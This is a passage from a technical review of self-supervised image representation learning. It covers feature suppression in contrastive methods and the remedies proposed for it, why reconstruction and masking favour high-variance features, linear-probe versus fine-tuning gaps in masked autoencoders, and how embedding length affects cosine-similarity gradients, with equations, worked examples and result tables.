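The larger digit must have caused the drop. Random crops can cut a small digit out of one view, but the small digit and the cropping policy were the same in every row. SimCLR always identified the larger digit with at least 97% accuracy. A lower temperature delayed the drop but didn't prevent it.

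Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all three datasets are synthetic and explain that competing features are very hard to control in large sets of realistic photographs.

### Different features at the same loss

Robinson and colleagues prove that an encoder can suppress features even when its InfoNCE loss is as low as possible, so suppression doesn't necessarily mean that training stopped too early. Suppose that an image has several independent features, each spread evenly over a sphere. An encoder that outputs only the colour feature gives both views of an image the same embedding (perfect alignment) and spreads all the embeddings evenly (perfect uniformity), so no encoder can have a lower loss as the number of negatives grows without limit. An encoder that outputs only shape reaches the same loss, because the loss depends only on how the embeddings are arranged.

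The proof relies on idealised features, and it shows only that both solutions exist. It doesn't predict which one a network will find.

*Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) shows how training can also get stuck. Embeddings with 50 dimensions are too small to hold everything about an image. Adding 150 zeros to each of the best possible 50-dimensional embeddings changes no dot product, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is still zero. The padded embeddings are therefore at a local minimum or a saddle point in 200 dimensions, where gradient descent can stall. The best achievable loss barely changes beyond about 200 dimensions, so a network can come close to it while still missing features. Li and colleagues add a second loss for predicting the input from the representation, which becomes large when the representation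 is missing information.

Researchers have also reported suppression in real photographs. On FairFace, a collection of labelled faces, contrastive features captured ethnicity at the expense of age and gender. Colour jitter can't solve this problem, because any augmentation that removed the dominant attribute would make that attribute harder to predict.

Encoders with a lower loss can even have worse features. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a synthetic dataset of images that vary in colour, shape and texture, with ten options for each. Encoders with a lower loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Among seven encoders trained on photographs overlaid with digits, those with a lower loss also tended to make fewer errors on the digits but more on the objects. These are correlations between separate runs,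 so they don't show that training one network for longer would remove shape information from its features.

### Harder negatives and implicit feature modification

If an easy feature separates most negatives, one response is to choose negatives that it can't separate. Robinson and colleagues tried this on Trifeature by lowering the temperature and by sampling negatives that were already close to the anchor, the view being matched. Both changes improved results for shape and texture but worsened them for colour.

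They prove why this can happen. Suppose every negative has the same colour as the anchor. To minimise the loss, the encoder must spread the red images evenly over the whole sphere, and the blue ones too. Both colours then have the same distribution of embeddings, which is the definition of suppression. Strong pressure to learn new features can therefore suppress an old one.

Harder negatives also can't fix a poor choice of positive pairs. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) trained contrastive encoders on real household records, drawing positive pairs from different times in the same household's history. Using the full record instead of 30 days reduced the features' measured advantage by 65% with ordinary negatives and by 29% with hard negatives, but hard negatives gave a smaller advantage at both lengths. The paper attributes the reductions to differences in behaviour between distant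 periods, which the encoder learns to discard when those periods are matched, even though the differences are useful.

Robinson and colleagues designed implicit feature modification (IFM) to avoid the trade between features. Editing the shape or colour of an image is difficult, so IFM changes the embeddings instead. It moves the positive away from the anchor and each negative towards it, by a distance ε, in the direction that raises the loss most. This weakens whatever feature currently separates them. The modified loss has a simple form:

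$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{(s_i^- + \varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

Here s⁺ is the anchor's cosine similarity with the positive, and sᵢ⁻ is its similarity with negative i. Training uses the average of this loss and the ordinary one, so keeping the features the network already uses still helps lower the loss.

The earlier InfoNCE example had a loss of 0.27, with a positive similarity of 0.9, negatives at 0.1 and −0.2, and a temperature of 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the positive similarity falls to 0.8, the negatives rise to 0.2 and −0.1, and the loss rises to 0.38. This has the same effect as counting each negative e^(2ε/τ) times, about 1.5 here. Training can therefore still reduce the loss after an easy feature has separated most of the pairs.

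On Trifeature, IFM improved linear-probe accuracy for colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures Robinson and colleagues tried. The gains on real images were smaller. On 100 ImageNet classes, IFM raised MoCo v2's accuracy from 80.4% to 80.7–81.1%, depending on ε. On lung scans from a study of chronic lung disease, IFM with ε = 0.1 raised R² for one measure of breathing capacity from 0.566 to 0.615. But the model predicted emphysema grade to within one step on 80.6% of scans, down from 81.8%, so IFM still improved some features while weakening others.

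### Why training may prefer the easy feature

Many encoders can have the same loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine which one training produces. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) point to gradient descent's tendency to find simple solutions. They study a linear network and measure simplicity by the norm of its weights, the square root of the sum of their squares.

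In their model, each image has a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not) and one of several background features that are irrelevant to the class. There are K features in all, and feature i has strength φᵢ. The network has p outputs, and its loss uses plain dot products without scaling the embeddings to length one. When p is no larger than K, the features compete for places according to this list:

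$$1,\quad \phi_1^2,\quad \phi_2^2,\quad \frac{\phi_3^2}{K-2},\ \ldots,\ \frac{\phi_K^2}{K-2}$$

After the initial 1, each entry is the variance of one feature across the images. The background variances are divided by K − 2 because each image has only one background feature. Xue and colleagues prove that if the class variance φ₁² is not among the p largest entries, the minimum-norm solution gives the class feature no weight. Other solutions with the same loss do use it, because the inputs have far more dimensions than there are training examples. Different weights can therefore fit the training data equally well but give different outputs on new images.

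Suppose there are four features, with variances of 0.5 for the class, 0.8 for the subclass, and 0.9 and 0.6 for two backgrounds. With four outputs, the minimum-norm solution keeps 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and drops the class. With a fifth output, it would keep the class too. An "easy" feature here is one that varies a lot between images, since a linear model has no other way to make shape harder than colour.

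Xue and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution. They note that researchers still disagree about whether it favours a small norm or a low rank in problems of this kind. Their simulations fit the conjecture. A linear network trained to convergence lost the class feature at about the point where an irrelevant feature's variance overtook that of the class feature.

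The theorem suggests using larger embeddings. Xue and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 photographs with one random bit added. A ResNet-18 classified the 20 broad categories with 23.5% accuracy at width 4, 52.3% at width 64 and 57.4% at width 128. But the wider networks were also larger throughout, so they might have scored higher even without the random bit.

A larger embedding doesn't always help. A second theorem applies when there are so many irrelevant features that almost every training image has its own, and the augmentation slightly disturbs the class feature but leaves the irrelevant ones unchanged. The minimum-norm solution then does not encode the class, however large the embedding is. This matches the MNIST result with 15 random bits, where larger embeddings did not restore accuracy. The remedy in this case is an augmentation that disrupts the irrelevant features.

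Labels can also help. On MNIST with random bits, adding a supervised contrastive loss raised accuracy from 61.2% to 79.4%. But when used alone, the supervised loss can erase differences within a class, even ones the network learned earlier in training. On CIFAR-100, a network trained on the 20 broad categories got better at separating the 100 fine ones for about 200 epochs and then got worse.

### Removing the easy feature some of the time

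In *Feature Dropout*, Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues argue that a good augmentation can destroy information that the downstream task needs, as long as it does so only some of the time. This differs from the usual argument for an augmentation, which is that it changes only what the task doesn't need. They point out that researchers who wanted complete insensitivity to colour could convert every image to greyscale, but in practice researchers convert only some images and shift the hue of others.

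To test the idea, Tamkin and colleagues overlaid CIFAR-10 photographs with shapes, digits or letters and removed the overlay at different rates during SimCLR pretraining. Removing it more often improved object recognition. Within a range of rates, a linear probe could still identify the overlay well, so the network had learned both features.

Their linear analysis explains why. The data have K features, and the network learns a direction θₖ for each. The score for matching view i with view j adds up the contributions of all the features:

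$$z_{ij} = \sum_{k} (\theta_k^\top u_k^{(i)})(\theta_k^\top v_k^{(j)})$$

where u and v are the two views. Since the softmax uses only the total, one well-learned feature can make the right answer nearly certain and weaken the gradient for all the others. Noise on that feature makes the answer less certain again. Tamkin and colleagues prove that after adding such noise, the next step of gradient descent brings every other direction θₖ closer to its true feature, on average, than the same step without noise. The result assumes that the noisy feature is already partly learned, that the others are not yet well learned and that the weights are small.

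The theorem covers a single training step. In simulations of longer training, adding noise to the dominant features greatly sped up the learning of weak ones and slightly impaired the learning of the dominant ones.

Removing a feature by hand requires knowing which one is too easy. Viewmaker networks avoid this requirement by training a second network to alter the images to make matching as hard as possible, within a limit on the total change. On the overlaid photographs, the second network learned to scribble over the digits and letters. The table compares this method with SimCLR's standard augmentations.

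| Pretraining images | Objects, standard | Objects, viewmaker | Overlay, standard | Overlay, viewmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 alone | 86.2% | 84.5% | – | – |
| With shapes | 76.0% | 79.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| With digits | 58.8% | 69.3% | 86.7% | 94.3% |
| With letters | 74.8% | 71.9% | 94.1% | 96.9% |

The viewmaker network was slightly worse on plain photographs, so it isn't just a better augmentation in general. It helped most with digit overlays, which had suppressed the objects most, but it did not help object recognition with letter overlays.

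Tamkin and colleagues also tested on CelebA, a set of real face photographs labeled for 40 attributes, such as smiling or blond hair. The average F1 score was 0.509 with the viewmaker network and 0.334 with the standard augmentations. This is evidence that the method captures more features in natural images, but it's unclear how much of the gain came from less suppression, because nobody controlled which attributes competed.

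### Learning features in stages

A single encoder trained to learn a new feature may lose an old one. *Learning the Unlearned* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training several encoders in turn and keeping them all. After ordinary contrastive training, the method groups images with similar features into clusters. The next encoder takes its negatives only from the anchor's cluster. If the first encoder sorted images by colour, the second has to tell apart images of the same colour. Later stages use the clusters from every earlier stage, and the final representation joins the outputs of all the encoders.

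With K clusters per stage, N stages can divide the images into as many as Kᴺ groups. This limits the number of stages, because each group must still contain enough images to fill a batch.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with the two earlier remedies, using SimCLR throughout. The first two columns come from Trifeature and the third from CelebA. The last two come from CIFAR-10 photographs with a randomly chosen MNIST digit added as a fourth channel.

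| Method | Colour | Shape | Smiling | Photograph | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 100% | 81% | 75% | 29% | 98% |
| Implicit feature modification | 100% | 99% | 70% | 11% | 99% |
| Feature Dropout | 78% | 75% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Three stages | 100% | 100% | 79% | 87% | 99% |

IFM brought the shape score close to perfect but lowered the scores for smiling and for the photographs, where chance is 10%. The adversarial form of Feature Dropout recovered most of the information about the photographs but lost some about colour and digits. Only the staged method improved or kept every score in the table. However, it trained three encoders for 200 epochs each, while the other two remedies trained one encoder for 200 epochs, so extra computing and a longer representation may explain some of its lead.

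The staged encoders learned the suppressed feature abruptly. In a run with two clusters per stage, they relied on the digits up to stage 4 and switched to the photographs at stage 5. Splitting the images into two clusters removes at most one bit of information from each comparison, so it may take several stages before the digits stop being useful.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP, a model trained to match photographs with captions. The MMVP benchmark tests it on pairs of real images that have very similar CLIP features but differ in some visible way, such as which direction a rabbit faces. Three extra stages raised the average score of a large CLIP model from 20.0% to 32.6%. Its orientation score fell from 26.7% to 6.7%, but scores move in steps of 6.7 points, so the drop probably reflects only three test items. Because the comparison is with the original model and each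 stage included further training on 12 million image–caption pairs, some of the gain may come from that training and not from the choice of negatives.

These remedies all change the loss, the views or the negatives and leave the dataset as it is, as *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) notes of earlier work on suppression. Researchers can also use what they already know about the structure of their images.

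### Splitting the embedding

In medical and satellite images, the feature that matters may be in one faint channel among many. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (Farndale, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpliCER, a method for such images. SpliCER divides each image into components, such as its channels, and embeds each component separately. The main encoder embeds the whole image, and SpliCER splits that embedding into equal chunks, one per component. The loss matches each chunk only to its own component's embedding.

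This stops the model from relying on an easy component alone, because the chunk for a faint channel can't match its target by using features from a bright one. It also keeps components that lack a feature from pushing the main encoder to discard it, as happens when every component must match the whole embedding. After pretraining, only the main encoder remains, and it can process new images without decomposing them.

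Farndale and colleagues first tested SpliCER on a synthetic dataset that joins a digit to a photograph, with 0 always beside a car and 1 beside a truck. After pretraining, they trained and tested a linear classifier on images with random digits, so it had to use the photograph. Standard pretraining gave 64% accuracy, where chance is 50% and a model pretrained on the photographs alone reached 72.6%. SpliCER, given the photograph as a separate component, reached 68.4%, closing about half of the gap.

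Training the network to match each joined image to its photograph did almost as well, at 68.3%, but accuracy on the digits fell from 99% to 70%, while SpliCER kept it at 99%.

The remaining tests used real images. The table shows linear-probe accuracy with SimCLR and with VICReg, which uses no negatives and instead keeps the numbers in the embedding varied and uncorrelated.

| Task | VICReg | VICReg with SpliCER | SimCLR | SimCLR with SpliCER |
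|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad cell types | 88.2% | 90.0% | 89.7% | 89.5% |
| T-cell subtypes | 56.7% | 81.4% | 55.4% | 84.7% |
| Land use from satellite images | 84.8% | 89.2% | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Cancer spread in lymph nodes | 68.2% | 82.3% | 83.5% | 86.7% |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | 84.5% | 87.2% | 84.6% | 91.2% |

The cell images come from bowel-cancer tissue and have 19 channels, most of them each showing where one protein is. Broad cell types differ in many channels, so standard training already did well at telling them apart. T cells, a kind of immune cell, have subtypes that look alike and differ mainly in three faint protein channels, one of which varies about a thousand times less than the DNA stain. The large gain on the subtypes and the small change on the broad types are what we would expect if the bright channels had suppressed the faint ones.

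In control experiments with VICReg, the gain came from splitting the embedding. Adding a branch for each channel without this split left T-cell accuracy at 55.5%, and giving each branch its own projection head lowered it to 52.2%. Splitting the embedding as well raised it to 81.6%.

But the results depended heavily on preprocessing. When Farndale and colleagues rescaled every channel to the same mean and variance, accuracy on the three T-cell subtypes fell to about 36% with or without SpliCER, which is close to chance. When they also clipped extreme values, SpliCER scored 67.9% on the subtypes and standard training 55.8%, but standard training did better on the broad cell types. All the pretraining cells came from one tissue slide and the test cells from another, so the size of the gain may differ in other samples.

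SpliCER also depends on a good way to divide the image. Some images can simply be split by channel, but for the lymph-node and X-ray tasks, Farndale and colleagues used existing programs to separate cell nuclei from the surrounding tissue, and lungs from the rest of the chest. A poor mask could direct the encoder to the wrong region, and for many images nobody knows in advance which parts matter. Splitting could also weaken a feature that spans several components, such as a pattern formed by two proteins in different channels. On satellite images limited to the three visible colour channels, SpliCER scored 79.7% and standard VICReg 79.8%, so dividing an image helps only when its parts hold different information.

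## Why reconstruction can miss the features a task needs

The random bits that stopped SimCLR from learning about photographs did little harm to a variational autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct the whole image. But when a network's code is too small to hold everything, minimising the squared error leads it to keep whatever changes the pixel values most. A sky that fills half the picture affects the error far more than the shape of a bird's beak.

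### How squared error ranks features

The effect is easiest to see in a linear autoencoder. Its encoder multiplies the input by a matrix to get k numbers, and its decoder multiplies those numbers by another matrix to rebuild the input. Training minimises the average squared error. The best solution is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the k directions in which the data vary most. The remaining error is the total variance of the directions it drops.

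Suppose each image has just two independent properties, both averaging zero. Background brightness has a variance of 9. The class feature is +1 for birds and −1 for aeroplanes, so with equal numbers of each its variance is 1. A code with one number can keep only one property:

| Property kept | Squared error | Variance explained | Accuracy of a classifier on the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 1 | 90% | 50% |
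| Class feature | 9 | 10% | 100% |

Training keeps the background, even with more images. Adding a second number to the code would preserve the class feature as well. If the class signal were stronger, at ±4, its variance would be 16 and training would keep it instead of the background.

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, looked for the same conflict in real images. They found the principal directions of the pixels, removed some of them from every image, and trained a small convolutional network to classify the filtered images. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the network reached 45% accuracy with the top directions, which hold 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom directions, which hold only 20%. (The two sets overlap slightly.) This experiment shows where the class information lies in the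 pixels, but not what an autoencoder learns from them.

The conflict was weaker for simpler images. Balestriero and LeCun also calculated how much of the label structure a linear code of a given size can capture. For images without backgrounds, a code with a fifth of the input's dimensions was enough to align the two tasks closely. The alignment was worse for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs but fewer classes. On TinyImageNet, the share of label structure captured rose only in proportion to the size of the code.

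A larger code has room for the low-variance features, but the model learns them late. Balestriero and LeCun found that several kinds of autoencoder learned the highest-variance directions first and the lowest-variance ones exponentially more slowly. They suggest that this is why a masked autoencoder's features are still improving after 1,600 epochs.

A low reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee useful features. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, adding a classification loss to one of each pair. At the same reconstruction error, accuracy ranged from about 50% to almost 90%. The networks could learn useful features with almost no increase in reconstruction error, but the pixel loss did little to favor those features.

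### When noise favours each method

In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) worked out when a linear model finds the useful features despite irrelevant variation. They use "joint embedding" to mean methods that match the features of two views, with or without negatives. Their version minimises the squared distance between the two views' features and requires the features to be uncorrelated and have equal variance, so that they can't all collapse to one value.

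In this model, some components of the input carry useful information and the others contain only noise. Let v be a component's variance across the dataset and a the variance that augmentation adds to it. With unlimited data, the closed-form solutions amount to giving each component a score and keeping the k highest:

$$\text{reconstruction: } \frac{v^2}{v+a} \qquad\qquad \text{joint embedding: } \frac{v}{v+a}$$

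The joint-embedding score is the share of a component's variation that doesn't come from augmentation. The reconstruction score is this share multiplied by v, which gives large components an advantage.

In the bird example, suppose augmentation adds a variance of 0.25 to the class feature. The class feature's score is then 1/1.25, or 0.8, under both methods. The next table shows how much variance augmentation must add to the background to bring the background's score below 0.8.

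| Background variance | Joint embedding | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | More than 2.25 | More than 92.25 |
| 0.1 | More than 0.025 | None |

With a strong background, reconstruction needs about 40 times as much help from augmentation as joint embedding does. With a weak background, reconstruction needs no help, but joint embedding still needs a little because a background that augmentation never changes would get the maximum score of 1. Van Assel and colleagues prove that, in general, joint embedding needs less help from augmentation when the noise is strong, and reconstruction needs less when it is weak. With a single useful component, the boundary between strong and weak noise is that component's variance.

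Both methods need augmentation that disturbs the irrelevant components enough, no matter how large the dataset is. A supervised linear model doesn't need this, because with enough examples it can learn from the labels which variation to ignore.

Balestriero and LeCun proved that adding Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction does not make a linear autoencoder more useful for any supervised task. This is because the reconstruction score, v²/(v + a), still rises with v when a is the same for every component, so the ranking of components stays the same. Noise helps only if it falls mainly on the components that are irrelevant to the task.

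Van Assel and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST digits that they had reduced to 50 components, adding another 50 components of noise. Reconstruction worked with almost any augmentation when the noise was weak, but failed under strong noise even with many samples. Joint embedding needed a minimum match between augmentation and noise at both noise levels, but performed much better than reconstruction when the noise was strong.

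They then trained deep networks on ImageNet photographs that they had corrupted in advance. Each cell below gives linear-probe accuracy at the mildest and most severe corruption levels, and the last column gives the average relative loss.

| Method | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 64.9% → 46.8% | 61.6% → 44.8% | 64.1% → 51.3% | 25.1% |
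| DINO | 68.7% → 60.2% | 67.6% → 59.0% | 69.4% → 64.9% | 10.5% |
| BYOL | 66.7% → 58.7% | 67.2% → 56.4% | 70.1% → 63.8% | 12.4% |

The results agree with the theory but are not a clean test of it. Pixelation and blur remove detail from an image, whereas the theory concerns added variation. BYOL also used a different architecture from the other two, and the experiment didn't include fine-tuning, which suits masked autoencoders better.

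An experiment on CIFAR-10 tested the role of augmentation more directly. On images with heavy fog, SimCLR reached 49.0% accuracy with its usual augmentations and 67.1% when the augmentations added more fog. Matching the augmentation to the corruption improved accuracy on most of the 16 corruptions, but not on spatter or changes in brightness.

### What masking changes

Masking helps in a different way from added noise, because it stops a pixel from predicting itself. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, compare the terms in the two losses that reward a linear autoencoder with a one-number code for using a direction **r**. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the pixels and ρ the share of them that is hidden, the rewards are proportional to

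$$\text{full reconstruction: } r^\top \Sigma r \qquad\qquad \text{masked prediction: } \rho(1-\rho)\, r^\top(\Sigma - \mathrm{diag}\,\Sigma)\, r$$

The diagonal of Σ holds each pixel's own variance. Masked prediction leaves it out and rewards only covariance between different pixels.

In a three-pixel example, two pixels contain the same class feature, with variance 1, plus independent noise with variance 0.5. The third contains only noise, with variance 9. Under full reconstruction, the reward for encoding the noisy pixel is 9, while the reward for encoding the direction shared by the other two is 2.5. Under masked prediction, ignoring the constant ρ(1 − ρ), these rewards are 0 and 1. Encoding the noisy pixel doesn't help because its noise can't be predicted from the other pixels.

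Medina Moreira and colleagues prove that this can decide whether the network finds the feature at all. In their model, one feature runs through all the pixels, and the noise level varies by pixel. Once the number of samples is a large enough multiple of the number of pixels, the masked autoencoder's weights partly line up with the feature. If the noise is uneven enough, PCA's alignment with the feature tends to zero however large that multiple is. When every pixel is equally noisy, masking is predicted to give no advantage.

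Ji, Deng and colleagues had shown earlier, in *The Power of Contrast for Feature Learning* (2021), that contrastive learning can benefit from the same mechanism. Each of their inputs has d coordinates and combines r useful features with independent noise of uneven strength. They randomly split the coordinates between two views, so the noise in a coordinate never appears in both and can't help to match them.

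The error here is the distance between the subspace the network learns and the true one, which is at most √r. When the noise is strong, an ordinary linear autoencoder's expected error stays above a fixed fraction of √r, even with unlimited data. The contrastive model's error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{r^{3/2}\log d}{d} + \sqrt{\frac{dr}{n}}$$

where n is the number of samples. This shrinks towards zero as the inputs get larger, provided that n grows faster than d. The proof assumes that each useful feature is spread over many coordinates. A feature confined to one pixel would disappear along with the noise. The loss uses plain dot products, so the result says nothing about cosine similarity.

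Ji and colleagues also show that masking alone is not enough. An autoencoder that receives a masked view and rebuilds only that view can still predict each visible pixel from itself, so it fails as before. The benefit in these linear models therefore comes from predicting one part of the input from another, which both masked autoencoders and contrastive models do.

Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025) give a small nonlinear example in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*, in which the two classes are intersecting discs in three dimensions. They compressed each point to two numbers and trained a classifier on 15 labelled points. Kernel PCA, a nonlinear form of PCA, gave no better features with 1,000 unlabelled points than with 10. VICReg, a joint-embedding method, improved with more data.

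The noise in the theorems is independent from pixel to pixel, but in a real photograph the pixels of a sky or lawn are correlated. A masked autoencoder can predict a hidden patch of sky from the sky around it, so training still rewards encoding the background.

This may be why the best mask varies so much. In Balestriero and LeCun's linear calculations, masking improved the features for CIFAR-100, but for a set of Arabic digits every mask larger than a single pixel made them worse. In experiments by He and colleagues, raising the masking ratio to 75% increased linear-probe accuracy from 54.6% to 73.5%. Hiding the same share of the image in large blocks instead of scattered patches lowered it to 63.9%.

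When a model predicts a hidden patch's features instead of its pixels, block masks work better than scattered ones. *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* (2026) compared eight families of masks for this kind of training. Scattered random masks gave 40.8% accuracy under a linear probe, and masks made of four blocks gave about 64%. In general, masks that hid content that couldn't be recovered from the rest of the image led to features with more class information and less pixel detail.

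Medina Moreira and colleagues found that drawing a new mask each time an image appeared gave better features than reusing one mask. The difference was clear only when training did not use random cropping and flipping, which already vary the prediction task.

### Why masked autoencoders do badly under linear probes but fine-tune well

The masked autoencoder from He and colleagues was over 11 points more accurate after fine-tuning than under a linear probe. In *Objectives Matter* (2023), Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues looked for the cause of this gap in a smaller, 12-block transformer. They compared the masked autoencoder with two joint-embedding methods, MoCo v3 and DINO, with all three pretrained on ImageNet.

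One reason is that the masked autoencoder's class information is spread over its layers. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for linear probes on the last layer alone, the last layer and the best earlier one, or all the layers.

| Method | Last layer | With best earlier layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 67.7% | 69.5% | 70.1% |
| MoCo v3 | 76.3% | 76.6% | 75.8% |
| DINO | 77.8% | 78.0% | 77.2% |

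Only the masked autoencoder gained much from its earlier layers. Giving the probe a second copy of the last layer's features didn't help, so the gain didn't come from having more inputs.

The last layer also contains some information that a linear probe can't use. A three-layer probe raised the masked autoencoder's accuracy by 1.3 points, while the other two methods gained less than half a point from a deeper probe. *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (2026) found a similar pattern on a fine-grained task with very few labels, where tree-based classifiers could use information in a masked autoencoder's features that a linear probe missed.

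These effects explain only a few of the roughly nine points that separate the masked autoencoder from MoCo v3. Invariance may account for some of the rest. Shekhar and colleagues trained a generative model to produce images from each encoder's features. With MoCo v3 or DINO features, the generated objects faced left in some images and right in others, so the features had lost the object's direction. With masked-autoencoder features, the objects always faced the same way as in the original photograph. A linear classifier has to learn that a dog facing left and a dog facing right belong to the same class, which is harder if their features differ.

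Fine-tuning makes up for these weaknesses. Shekhar and colleagues compared the layers of two networks and found that fine-tuning made the masked autoencoder resemble a pretrained MoCo v3, with the largest changes in its attention layers. After fine-tuning, adding features from earlier layers did not improve a linear probe, and the features no longer depended on which way an object faced. The network had learned from labels the kind of invariance that joint-embedding methods learn from augmentation. The attention weights also moved fairly directly to their new values, which suggests that pretraining had given them a good starting point.

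A poor linear probe is weak evidence of negative transfer for a masked autoencoder. The fine-tuned network did better than the one trained from scratch at every masking ratio that He and colleagues tried. But the margin was only 0.3 percentage points when they hid 75% of the image in large blocks, with 82.8% accuracy after fine-tuning and 82.5% from scratch.

### Where reconstruction transfers best

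If reconstruction loses features that barely affect the pixels, it should work best when the task needs spatial detail or when the model reconstructs a meaningful target. The evidence broadly supports this.

An object detector must predict each object's location as well as its class. Shekhar and colleagues froze the three encoders and trained a detector on each, using the COCO dataset. The scores are average precision, which measures how well the detector finds objects and places their boxes. DINO normally trains on several crops of different sizes, but the version in the table was trained without them.

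| Encoder | All objects | Small objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 30.3 | 18.7 | 39.9 |
| MoCo v3 | 28.8 | 15.5 | 40.2 |
| DINO, without multiple crops | 30.0 | 17.6 | 40.8 |

The masked autoencoder had the lowest probe accuracy in classification but led here because it did better on small objects. Its advantage was modest, and standard DINO beat it. Changing the augmentation had more effect than choosing between pixels and features as the target.

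A missing word usually carries more meaning than a missing image patch, as He and colleagues point out. BERT, a language model that predicts hidden words, typically hides only 15% of them and needs almost no decoder. More meaningful targets may also have helped GraphMAE, the most reliable method in the graph comparison, because the node features it reconstructed came from a language model.

Changing the pixel target has had less effect. When He and colleagues adjusted each patch to the same average brightness and contrast before prediction, accuracy rose by 0.5 points after fine-tuning and by 0.4 under a linear probe. When the network predicted only each patch's leading principal components, accuracy fell by 0.3 and 1.2 points respectively. Both changes are in the direction expected from variance ranking, but they are small. Brightness and contrast within a patch are evidently not the main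 obstacle, although variation across whole images could be.

Joint embedding can also perform worse than other methods on classification. In the low-data study, DINOv3 features were the weakest with every type of classifier. Pretraining may have made them insensitive to the small differences the task depended on, much as training with colour jitter can remove information about a flower's colour.

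The strongest counterexample is Pixio, a masked autoencoder from *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025). With three changes to the original method and two billion images from the web, it matched or outperformed DINOv3. Predicting pixels therefore doesn't prevent an encoder from learning features that transfer well. This is consistent with Balestriero and LeCun's analysis, in which an encoder with enough capacity and training can learn the low-variance features after the high-variance ones. But Pixio changed both the method and the data, so it's unclear how much of its success came from scale alone.

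## What cosine similarity does to the complexity of the feature map

Most contrastive losses depend only on the angles between embeddings, whereas a masked autoencoder's loss depends on pixel values. An embedding's length still affects how fast the network learns. Scaling every embedding to length one puts them on a sphere, and spreading them evenly over it can push similar inputs far apart. Some researchers think this makes the features less robust when the data change.

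### The gradient of cosine similarity

Let **z** be an embedding and **w** its positive partner, with an angle φ between them. If ẑ and ŵ are the same vectors scaled to length one, their cosine similarity is s = ẑ·ŵ = cos φ. Differentiating with respect to **z** gives

$$\nabla_z s = \frac{1}{\|z\|}\left(\hat w - s\,\hat z\right)$$

The first term comes from the dot product and the second from dividing by the length of **z**. The dot product of this gradient with ẑ is (s − s)/‖z‖ = 0, so the gradient is perpendicular to **z**, as expected, since lengthening **z** doesn't change its angle to **w**. Subtracting sẑ leaves only the part of ŵ perpendicular to **z**, which has length sin φ, so the gradient has length sin φ/‖z‖.

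A step at right angles to a vector always makes it longer. With learning rate γ, Pythagoras' theorem gives the new length:

$$\|z'\|^2 = \|z\|^2 + \frac{\gamma^2\sin^2\phi}{\|z\|^2}$$

Suppose **z** has length 2, its similarity to **w** is 0.6 and the learning rate is 1. Then sin φ is 0.8 and the gradient has length 0.4. One step raises the similarity to 0.745 and the length to 2.04. If **z** had length 20, the gradient would have length 0.04 and one step would raise the similarity only to 0.602. Making the embedding ten times longer cuts the gain in similarity to roughly a hundredth, because the step is ten times shorter and a step of the same size turns a longer vector less.

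The InfoNCE gradient is a weighted sum of these cosine gradients, one for each of the other views in the batch, so it is also perpendicular to **z** and shrinks as **z** grows.

The gradient vanishes when the two embeddings point in opposite directions, because sin 180° is 0, even though the loss for a positive pair is then at its highest. *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss* (Draganov, Vadgama and Bekkers, 2024) reports that this matters little. After one epoch, between 2% and 28% of positive pairs were more than 90° apart, depending on the method and dataset. By epoch 16, at most 1% were. In simulations with random vectors, large angles roughly doubled the number of steps needed to align the pairs, while long embeddings multiplied it by about 100.

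### How embedding length affects training

These results apply when gradient descent moves each embedding directly. In a real network, all the embeddings come from the same weights, so an update for one image moves the others too. Weight decay also shortens embeddings by shrinking the weights. The next table shows nearest-neighbour accuracy and mean embedding length on CIFAR-10 in experiments by Draganov and colleagues.

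| Weight decay | SimCLR accuracy | SimCLR length | SimSiam accuracy | SimSiam length | BYOL accuracy | BYOL length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.3% | 16.4 | 47.9% | 31.4 | 47.3% | 30.1 |
| 0.000005 | 75.7% | 13.5 | 48.2% | 24.5 | 47.8% | 23.2 |
| 0.0005 | 81.3% | 0.41 | 73.3% | 0.81 | 74.3% | 0.70 |
| 0.005 | 54.0% | 0.10 | 57.2% | 0.47 | 78.0% | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 10.0% | 0.0 | 10.0% | 0.0 | 10.0% | 0.0 |

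Shorter embeddings were associated with higher accuracy, up to a point. With the strongest weight decay, every network collapsed and did no better than guessing. But weight decay affects much besides embedding length, so the table can't show that length caused the differences.

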